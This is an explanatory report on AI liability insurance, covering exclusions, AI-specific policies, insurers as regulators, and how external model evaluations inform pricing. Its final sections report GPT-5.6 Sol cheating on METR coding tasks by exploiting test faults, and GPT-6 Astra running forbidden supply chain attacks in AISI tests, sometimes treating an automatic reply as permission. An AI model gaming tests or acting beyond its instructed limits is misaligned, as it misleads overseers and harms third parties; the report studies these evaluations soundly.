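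These are state-level records, so one insurer that filed the same form in 30 states would presumably appear at least 30 times. That makes the total a poor measure of how many insurers want to exclude AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report by the news site The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

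The count may be too low because it leaves out specialist insurers that don't have to file their forms with the states. Trades Coverage also has a commercial interest in making contractors worry about their policies, but anyone can check the public filings.

A filing in force allows an insurer to put the exclusion in its policies but does not require it to. AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and CSIS reports that AIG has no current plans to use this one. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that it might stay unclear how widely insurers were using the exclusions until clients started to renew their policies. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and says companies should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data loss or professional services, that an insurer could apply to AI.

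Some customers are also pushing back. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Clients of a broker that size have some bargaining power, but a small builder may accept whatever the renewal contains. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from the regulated mainstream market that restores the cover contractors lose to the exclusions.

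### Policies that cover AI by name

Affirmative AI coverage is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. The longest-running example is aiSure, which the reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018. Munich Re and the client agree on how well a model should perform at a particular job, and Munich Re pays if the model does worse.

Suppose a company sells software that screens mortgage applications and guarantees its customers an error rate of no more than 2%. Munich Re examines the software and agrees to pay if it breaches the guarantee. If the software screens 100,000 applications and gets 3% wrong, it has made 1,000 more mistakes than the guarantee allows. At $500 for each excess mistake, Munich Re owes $500,000.

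This avoids most of the problems that make AI hard to insure. The insurer can measure the failure rate itself, since a test on 10,000 old applications would measure a 2% error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The contract sets the cost of each mistake, and every guarantee has a limit that caps the insurer's loss. Leung and colleagues add that regular reports from clients let Munich Re notice early if many guarantees start to fail together. A Munich Re spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that its policy against AI errors covers up to $50 million.

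Newer sellers cover a wider range of losses. Armilla, which started selling AI liability insurance in April 2025, covers losses from poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulations. It raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Testudo opened the same month and covers lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million for harm from AI agents. Its clients include ElevenLabs, which makes AI-generated voices.

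AIUC links its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers selling AI policies often run simulations to measure a system's error rate, which it describes as effectively an audit. The evidence for AIUC-1 and for Armilla's product warranties includes public catalogues of known attacks on AI systems, which change faster than policies do. Leung and colleagues found that a new list of threats to AI agents' add-on skills came out in March 2026, and that by May no insurer had revised its policy wording to reflect it.

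The tests give an insurer an error rate for the system the client will use, which a customer rarely gets from a system card. Like a buyer's own tests, they are much weaker evidence about rare failures.

Armilla, Testudo and AIUC also stand to lose less than their names on the policies suggest. All three are managing general agents, which assess clients and sell policies while other insurers, many of them at Lloyd's, pay most or all of the claims. An agent that earns commission on each sale could be tempted to accept weak test results. The insurers behind it can withdraw if losses mount, but there have been so few claims that this could take years.

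Buyers also have to read the definitions carefully. Bloomberg Law found that some policies cover only models the client has listed by name, and only for the purpose the client declared. If the accountancy firm had insured its use of Claude Opus 5 on those terms in August, it might have lost its cover by switching to Opus 5.5 in September. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the client can't explain, and that could include every large language model.

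### What insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by checking 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents. They found no relevant position for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they coded 53% as affirmative, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded.

The percentages depend heavily on what went into the grid and may make the market look more generous than it is. Of the 26 entries, 14 are products that advertise AI cover. Leung and colleagues also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's website mentioned it, even though the contract might exclude it, and they call their figure an upper bound. They coded the ISO exclusions as removing only three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's exclusion, but warned that a broad reading of "arising out of" in the ISO exclusions could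 remove many more.

CSIS reproduces a map, adapted from work by Aon, that shows nearly the opposite. It checks 14 AI risks against eight ordinary kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This makes coverage look scarcer than it is, because a company needs only one policy that pays for a given loss. For example, patent claims have always needed specialist insurance, so it means little that seven other policies exclude them.

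Both maps are more informative risk by risk than in total. Leung and colleagues found several sellers of cover for false answers, copyright claims, leaked information and biased decisions. They found no product that protects insurers against a fault in one widely used model that affects thousands of clients. This fits the pricing problem, because the risks with several sellers are mostly ones where one client's failure has a limited cost and doesn't spread.

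What the sellers cover does not seem to follow how often incidents occur. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion paper by Leung and colleagues, compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets less accurate as the world changes, though the records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. The records may explain some of this mismatch, because a company whose model slowly gets worse has no reason to announce it. Insurers may also prefer risks they can measure, and a model's accuracy is easier to measure than the risk of new kinds of fraud.

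### Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI in

Several cyber insurers have used new wording to confirm that they cover AI. Coalition added AI to its basic cyber policy in 2025, and that December it announced cover for the cost of responding to deepfakes. AXA XL added cover in October 2024 for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In June 2026, CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven kinds of policy. In Leung and colleagues' grid, Coalition's AI wording covers 41 of the 55 threats, more than any other product except AIUC's.

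Cyber insurers have an advantage here because many AI losses are familiar to them. A leaked file costs about the same whether a hacker or an AI agent leaked it, and they have years of claims for leaked files. According to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, Jaymin Kim, a specialist at Marsh, argues that AI is a new way to cause known kinds of harm and needs no separate category of insurance.

The cover still has gaps. AXA XL's addition applies to companies that build or deploy their own generative models, not to those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Many cyber policies are also gaining exclusions for biased algorithms or manipulated models, according to the National Law Review. CSIS notes that if a policy has an old definition of "user" as an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for what an AI agent does by itself.

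The biggest gap in coverage is physical harm. Digi24 reports that cyber policies usually exclude injury and physical damage, which companies have traditionally insured through general liability. If the pharmacy's general liability insurer adds the CG 40 47 exclusion, both policies may exclude the poisoning of a customer who followed the chatbot's advice.

### How much cover a frontier developer can buy

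Most of these products are meant for companies that use AI or build small systems on top of someone else's model. The developers of those models face much larger claims. In October, Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, but all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses.

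CSIS was still using the $300 million figure in its 2026 paper. If the figure is correct, the cover is six times the largest limits that Munich Re and AIUC offer, but it would pay for only a fifth of a settlement like Anthropic's. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it. "The reality is—it just doesn't exist on planet Earth," he said. He sells AI insurance and gains from talk of a shortage, but National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic has conceded much the same in its share prospectus.

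Insurers also have trouble judging the most advanced models because they often lack access to them. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Even so, the largest developers buy specialist AI policies. The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers sell these partly as reassurance for regulators and investors, since even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and risked money on it. How much it should reassure them depends on the policy's limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same amount whether the developer's model causes $50 million of harm or $50 billion. It has good reason to check how often the model might cause a large claim, but no financial reason to check how far the harm could exceed the limit.

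## Insurers as private regulators: the records of nuclear power and cyber

An insurer can exclude a risk, charge more for it, or try to make its clients safer. Pollution insurers send engineers to check how a landfill was built, and some car insurers monitor how their customers drive. Some legal scholars think that insurers do this well enough to take over some of government regulators' work, and that they could do the same for AI.

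### The case for insurers and the case against

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers are often better than governments at collecting and using information about risk. Insurers also have a financial reason to act on it, because once a client has paid its premium, every accident the client avoids saves the insurer money. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can require it, lower its prices and win customers.

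In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of the article, Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Lojack discourages car theft in general, so other car owners share the benefit, and too few people buy one. An insurer that covers many of those cars gets more of the benefit, and often takes 20% off the premium for anyone who installs a Lojack. Owners can compare the discount with the price of the device and decide whether to buy it, a choice they wouldn't have if the law required it.

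Workers' compensation is another example. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that after US states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers' inspectors and engineers helped to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved in those years, so it is hard to know how much of the drop was due to insurers. Evidence from drivers is more direct. In a US study that Trout (2025) cites in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, although safer drivers were also more likely to sign up.

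Trout also describes objections that the legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz published in 2022. They think insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance creates. A driver who has to pay the first $1,000 of any claim will probably take more care than one with full cover, but she has no more reason to be careful than a driver with no insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competition can discourage safety work. If an insurer pays engineers to make a factory safer, a competitor that paid nothing can offer the factory a lower premium the next year.

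A liability insurer can also reduce its losses without preventing harm, because it pays only when a client is legally responsible. Trout cites research on employment insurers that mostly coached companies on how to avoid lawsuits, not on how to treat their staff better. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that when cyber insurers pay ransoms, they help hackers fund more attacks, which increases demand for cyber insurance.

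### When insurance reduces harm

Trout thinks both sides have mostly collected examples, so he proposes a test. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates.

Suppose a company would cause $100 million of harm a year without insurance, and buying insurance makes it less careful, which raises the harm to $110 million. If the insurer's inspections then prevent $25 million of harm, the total falls to $85 million and the insurance has helped. If they prevent only $5 million, the total is $105 million, and the public would have been safer had the company stayed uninsured.

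Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. He says that AIUC did not fund the paper and that he finished the research before joining. His employer could still benefit if governments came to see insurers as regulators.

An insurer can improve a client's precautions only if the client was taking too little care. Trout expects that to be more common when a rare disaster harms outsiders than when a product harms its buyers, who can stop buying it. He thinks frontier developers take too little care, for several reasons. They are racing for market share, and competitors benefit from any safety research they pay for. All of them would suffer if one caused an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that helped turn the American public against nuclear power, but each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. A large enough catastrophe could bankrupt them before they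 had paid the victims. And the developer that moves fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

Whether an insurer would correct any of this depends partly on how large its clients are. Inspecting thousands of small companies costs too much, so insurers do most of their safety work with large ones. Insurance insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

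Whether insurance makes companies more careful also depends on the risk. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against catastrophic leaks and spills seemed to make them more careful. An insurer that one disaster could ruin has to study the danger beforehand instead of learning about it from claims.

But it needs fairly stable laws and harm that appears soon. Asbestos led to lawsuits decades after people had breathed it in, when raising a company's premium could no longer prevent the harm. The insurer must also have foreseen the danger. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and got through COVID-19 fairly well, while those that covered business interruption hadn't expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

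Trout prefers a mutual insurer, which its clients own. The members pay for each other's accidents and share any savings, so they have good reason to watch one another. He also prefers one dominant insurer to several competing ones, because it is more likely to keep the clients it has made safer.

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have. Courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does, so a dominant insurer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. For this reason, among others, Trout favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Geistfeld, in an abstract that LexBlog reposted, objects that strict liability makes buyers pay twice, because the price of a product would include the maker's liability insurance for injuries that the buyer's health insurance already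 covers. This objection applies better to faulty products than to disasters that hurt people who never bought anything.

### Nuclear power

When the US government first let private companies run nuclear plants, most utilities stayed out because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. It settled who would be liable for an accident, required plants to carry insurance, and committed the government to helping with losses above the insured amount.

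The industry now provides most of the money, in two layers. Since January 2024, each plant site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. There are about 95 reactors, so the second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. An accident that cost $2.4 billion would use up the site's insurance and then cost the owners $20 million per reactor. If the cost exceeded both layers, Congress would have to decide who pays the rest.

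American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, has a monopoly on the first layer. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect plants, and it adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants with poor engineering ratings. The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants and the cost of long shutdowns.

ANI's members had almost no accidents to learn from, but Trout argues that they priced the risk well. A 1981 study worked backwards from their premiums and found that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of running one reactor. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. Across 100 reactors, that is the difference between such damage every four years and every 200 years. A 1992 study of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

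That does not prove the insurers understood reactors better, because a premium with a large margin for uncertainty can look like a high estimate of the risk. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, so an estimate of one accident in 400 reactor-years would be far too pessimistic for the plants of recent decades.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects plants and can shut them down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, scores plants on a safety index that it mostly keeps private. ANI's ratings tend to agree with the regulator's reports and the institute's index. This suggests that ANI's engineers are measuring something real, but it also makes the insurers' contribution hard to isolate. Critical safety incidents have become less than a tenth as common, and Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit,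 but operators who feared a government shutdown would have had reason to improve anyway.

### Cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the hope behind the meeting that insurers would study their claims to find which security measures worked, then give discounts to clients that used them. Insurers, it was hoped, could also update their policies every year, much faster than a government could change its rules.

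The market grew, but insurers learned much less than the experts had hoped. Companies left many attacks unreported, and hackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers also had a reason not to collect details, since someone suing their client might obtain them. Trout adds that lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped forensic investigators from sharing findings even with the company that was hacked. The lawyers wanted to avoid creating evidence of negligence, but withholding the findings made it harder for the company to fix the weakness.

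Insurers also struggled to assess clients. Most relied on long questionnaires, which can miss a lot. For example, a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A proper technical inspection is expensive, and an insurer that wants to grow quickly has reason to skip it.

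Schwarcz and Wolff say most cyber insurers set premiums by a client's revenue and industry. Two hospitals with equal revenue would pay about the same premium, even if one had spent $2 million more on security.

Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost them about $3 billion. This is consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's view, since they accept that knowing clients' revenue and industry may be enough to keep an insurer solvent. An insurer can predict its total claims fairly well without knowing which precautions prevent them. Trout concedes that total claims are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual clients, and that insurers also protected themselves with exclusions and low limits. By his figures, NotPetya cost the world about $10 billion,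 of which insurers paid about $3 billion.

The two sides also disagree about a surge in ransomware claims around 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff take it as evidence of how little insurers understood the risk. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent people home to work on poorly protected computers. Whatever the cause, insurers responded with large premium increases, which gave clients no information about which precautions would have helped.

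Multi-factor authentication is the best example in the insurers' favor. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make it standard. Trout adds that insurers now agree on requiring both it and software that detects intruders, and that they scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. This progress came late. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and says it never built a system for verifying clients' security that would have let insurers improve that security.

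In 2022, because insurers still had not collected the data, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff think governments should require reports and audits for AI now rather than wait another decade.

### Which record frontier AI resembles

Frontier AI has something in common with both industries.

| | Nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
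| Clients | A few dozen operators | Companies of every size | A handful of developers |
| Pace of change | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Main source of harm | Accidents | Attackers | Accidents and attackers |
| Claims history at the start | Almost none | Little | Almost none |
| Does the law require cover? | Yes | Generally no | No |

AI has few developers, which supports the comparison with nuclear power because one insurer could afford to inspect them all closely. The lack of past claims doesn't rule out the comparison, since American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) also began without any.

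The pace of change is a bigger problem. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspector's findings stay useful for years, but Anthropic released a successor to Claude Opus 5 after two months. Trout answers that AI is much easier to test than a reactor, because an insurer can attack a live model cheaply to see how it fails. This should work for common failures, but for rare ones an insurer has the same problem as the buyer who ran 1,000 clean tests and still couldn't rule out thousands of failures a year.

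The threat of attackers also makes AI risk more like cyber risk. Trout expects attackers to matter less for AI than for cyber, but he accepts that insurers find it harder to prevent deliberate misuse than accidents. If criminals learn to bypass a model's safeguards, a safety rating issued a month earlier may be of very little use.

The legal difference matters most. Nuclear insurers had a law that settled who would pay and made every operator buy cover, while AI insurers have neither settled liability nor compulsory cover. The Institute for Law & AI warned in comments published in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since a company that won't have to pay for a harm has little reason to insure against it. Without new laws, insurance for frontier developers will probably develop more like cyber insurance. So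 will insurance for companies that use AI, which, like cyber insurers' clients, are numerous and depend on a few suppliers.

Trout thinks even crude insurance pricing would help. If a premium depends only on how widely a developer deploys its models, a developer that doubles its deployment pays about twice as much. That gives it a reason to expand more slowly, but no reason to spend more on safeguards, because a more careful developer with the same deployment would pay the same premium.

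### Compulsory cover through a mutual

To get closer to the nuclear model, Trout wants the government to require insurance for a short list of catastrophes. Only the few leading developers would have to buy it, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude chemical and biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers also could not use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive is not independent enough to restrain its owner.

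He contrasts this with a broad requirement for many AI companies to carry about $100 million of insurance each for all kinds of harm. Insurers would probably sell that cover without studying the risk closely and exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

After talking to insurers, Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. He wants developers to fill the gap by forming a mutual. If they refused, the government could force insurers into a pool like ANI, though the pool would charge more than a mutual. At a premium of 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year. Trout thinks the leading developers could afford high premiums.

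The nuclear precedent for an AI mutual is weaker than it looks. The nuclear operators' mutual insures its members' own plants, so members that neglect safety risk their own property, whereas an AI mutual would pay for harm to third parties. American utilities also mostly served separate regions, while AI developers compete directly. A developer might not want a competitor's engineers examining its unreleased model, and members that all wanted to release quickly could agree to inspect one another leniently. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual because they employ most of the experts, but this would make the inspectors less independent.

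A mutual with five members would also spread the loss very little. If they shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million. Trout accepts that pooling doesn't work well for such rare and severe risks, and expects the benefit to come from prevention. The members would have a strong reason to stop each other from causing a claim, but US antitrust law would bar them from arbitrarily excluding a developer they distrusted.

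Trout also takes seriously the worry that private inspectors could stop governments from building their own expertise. He replies that private inspectors and governments can work together, as when car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. The record of nuclear power supports his reply, since its insurers worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant.

### A federal backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson and introduced in stages, to pay for catastrophic, correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents, which would be cheaper and would give insurers the data they lack on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are.

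The terrorist attacks of September 2001 show why a government might want a plan ready before insurers withdraw cover. Insurers had been including terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After losing $32.5 billion, they limited or withdrew this cover. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Major construction projects stalled because banks often wouldn't lend without terrorism insurance, and the government had to step in.

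Cyber insurers have asked for a similar backstop, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that it is unclear which attacks the government would count as catastrophic and what it would require of insurers in return. A backstop also creates moral hazard if developers get it for less than it is worth. Price-Anderson limits this by making other reactor owners pay before taxpayers do, but this works because there are so many reactors. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to match the $15 billion in the nuclear industry's second layer.

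### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that investors cover AI disasters instead, through catastrophe bonds like those for hurricanes. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors every year for risking some or all of it. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could profit from such a market.

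They estimate the price by assuming that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors want extra for taking a risk that nobody understands well, which Reti and Weil put at four to six times the expected loss:

annual payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

If five developers each paid $10 million a year in premiums, their combined $50 million would buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement, though Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

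Under the bonds, riskier developers would pay more through a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety. If a developer with $100 million of cover paid 10% a year with a good score and 14% with a bad one, improving its score would save it $4 million a year. That is little compared with the hundreds of millions that Reti and Weil say frontier developers already spend on safety and compliance. Somebody would also have to build an index that measured catastrophic risk accurately, which would require the same information that insurers lack.

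Reti and Weil consider several ways to decide when the bonds pay. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of a certain amount of computing resources, would be quicker, but one of their readers asked what it would mean for an AI to control something that a human nominally owned. Payment could also depend on total AI losses across the industry, though a careless developer would then share the cost of its failures with careful ones.

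The bonds might also be hard to sell. Hurricanes rarely affect the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably bring down the price of AI shares just as bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that AI was more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally stay away because they couldn't tell what would count as a catastrophe.

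## What outside testing of Claude Mythos Preview and other models told insurers

An insurer that wants to charge careless developers more than careful ones has to measure how dangerous their models are. Developers and outside testers publish many test results. In June 2026, Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, examined whether these results help insurers set prices and concluded that most don't.

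### What insurers want from a test

Insurers need to know how models fail, how often they fail, and whether many clients' models could fail together, according to Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security (quoted in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). The answers would help an insurer estimate the severity and frequency of claims and the risk of correlated losses.

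Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports Gallagher Re's objections to them. The best models now score so close to 100% on several benchmarks that an insurer can barely tell them apart. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95% on a test of advanced science questions. Developers are also increasingly training models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. A model with a high score can still invent facts or misread an instruction in a way that gets a client sued.

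Benchmark scores also don't show whether models fail on the same tasks. If two models each get 98% of 10,000 tasks right, both will fail on about four of them if their mistakes are unrelated, but could fail on the same 200 if they share the same weaknesses. An insurer with half its clients on each model would be much better protected if the mistakes were unrelated. Gallagher Re worries that training for the same benchmarks makes models more alike.

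Gallagher Re wants evaluators to test models with realistic and hostile inputs, and to repeat the tests when developers update their models. Such testing need not be expensive. Running Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a broad set of benchmarks, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. Tests of a client's own system would cost extra, but an insurer could probably afford them for a large policy. Gallagher Re has a commercial interest, since it would earn money from arranging AI liability insurance, which it calls the next major area of growth.

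### Models that only selected organisations can use

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. The eleven partners named in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* include a large bank but no insurer. Pocock calls Mythos Preview a new category of model, since developers had previously either sold access to their models or let people download them.

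The restriction makes misuse less likely because fewer people can use the model, but it also stops insurers from testing it. Rosanes quotes Pocock's view that a model nobody can independently evaluate "cannot be meaningfully priced". According to Risk & Insurance, Gallagher Re expects the uncertainty to lead to higher premiums, narrower cover or both.

A company that doesn't use Mythos Preview could still be harmed, since a criminal with a similar model could attack any company with weak security. Gallagher Re compares the situation with 2017, when leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency preceded the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. It also cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

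Restricting one model may not help for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, did about as well as Mythos Preview on the same hacking tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent models anyone can download matched the hacking skills of leading models released four to seven months earlier.

Insurers couldn't test Mythos Preview, but AISI could, and its published results give an idea of how much an insurer could learn from independent evaluation. But AISI's access is not guaranteed. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share their latest models with British testers until American testing was finished. The UK government says it has since worked with the White House to keep its access.

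### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

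AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it access to the network, and let it process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Nobody defended the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

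Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished 6 times out of 10. Two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was probably better, because it also finished a second network, which no model had done before. Both versions had the same name, so an insurer that listed covered models by name might not have noticed the change.

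To turn the result into a premium, a cyber insurer would have to estimate how much criminals using the model could cost each client:

expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of getting round safeguards × chance of getting in × chance of success once inside × damage

AISI measured only the chance of success once inside. The other figures in this table are invented.

| | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
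|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per client per year | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of getting round the developer's safeguards | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Chance of getting into the client's network | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Chance of success once inside | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Damage from a successful attack | $500,000 | $2 million | 4 |
| **Expected yearly loss per client** | **$7.50** | **$240,000** | **32,000** |

The high estimate is 32,000 times the low one, but the difference between AISI's two results explains only a factor of two. Even the 30% figure could be too high for a real client, because real networks often have defenders.

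### A harder network, eight months later

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

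A result of 12 out of 12 is much stronger statistical evidence than 3 out of 10. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would achieve it less than one time in 20. But it still measures only the chance of success once inside the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that during the tests AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended.

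The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British companies' networks by themselves. It also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Insurers usually set a price for a year, which is awkward when models improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, that length would grow almost sixfold during a one-year policy. AISI says the trend is not a forecast, though Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above it.

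### How cheating changes a score

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

The model often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task ruled out. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

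| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A software company that needs honest work would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored the rules might count some of it as success, since the model found a way to reach the goal. METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

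None of the figures measures the chance of harm. An insurer whose client used GPT-5.6 Sol to write software would need to know how often the model broke rules during ordinary work, how often the client failed to notice, and how much the resulting faults cost. A longer time horizon could reduce claims if the model made fewer mistakes, or increase them if the client trusted it with more important work.

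METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this partly on test scores that OpenAI gave it. It also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on this kind of evaluation as formal oversight.

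### Attacks that nobody asked for

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would stay within its instructions during simulated security work. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people build into their products, even though that software was out of bounds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

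AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate filters meant to block such attacks in the product OpenAI sells. The model often requested permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI made the limits clearer, the model still carried out attacks, but only occasionally.

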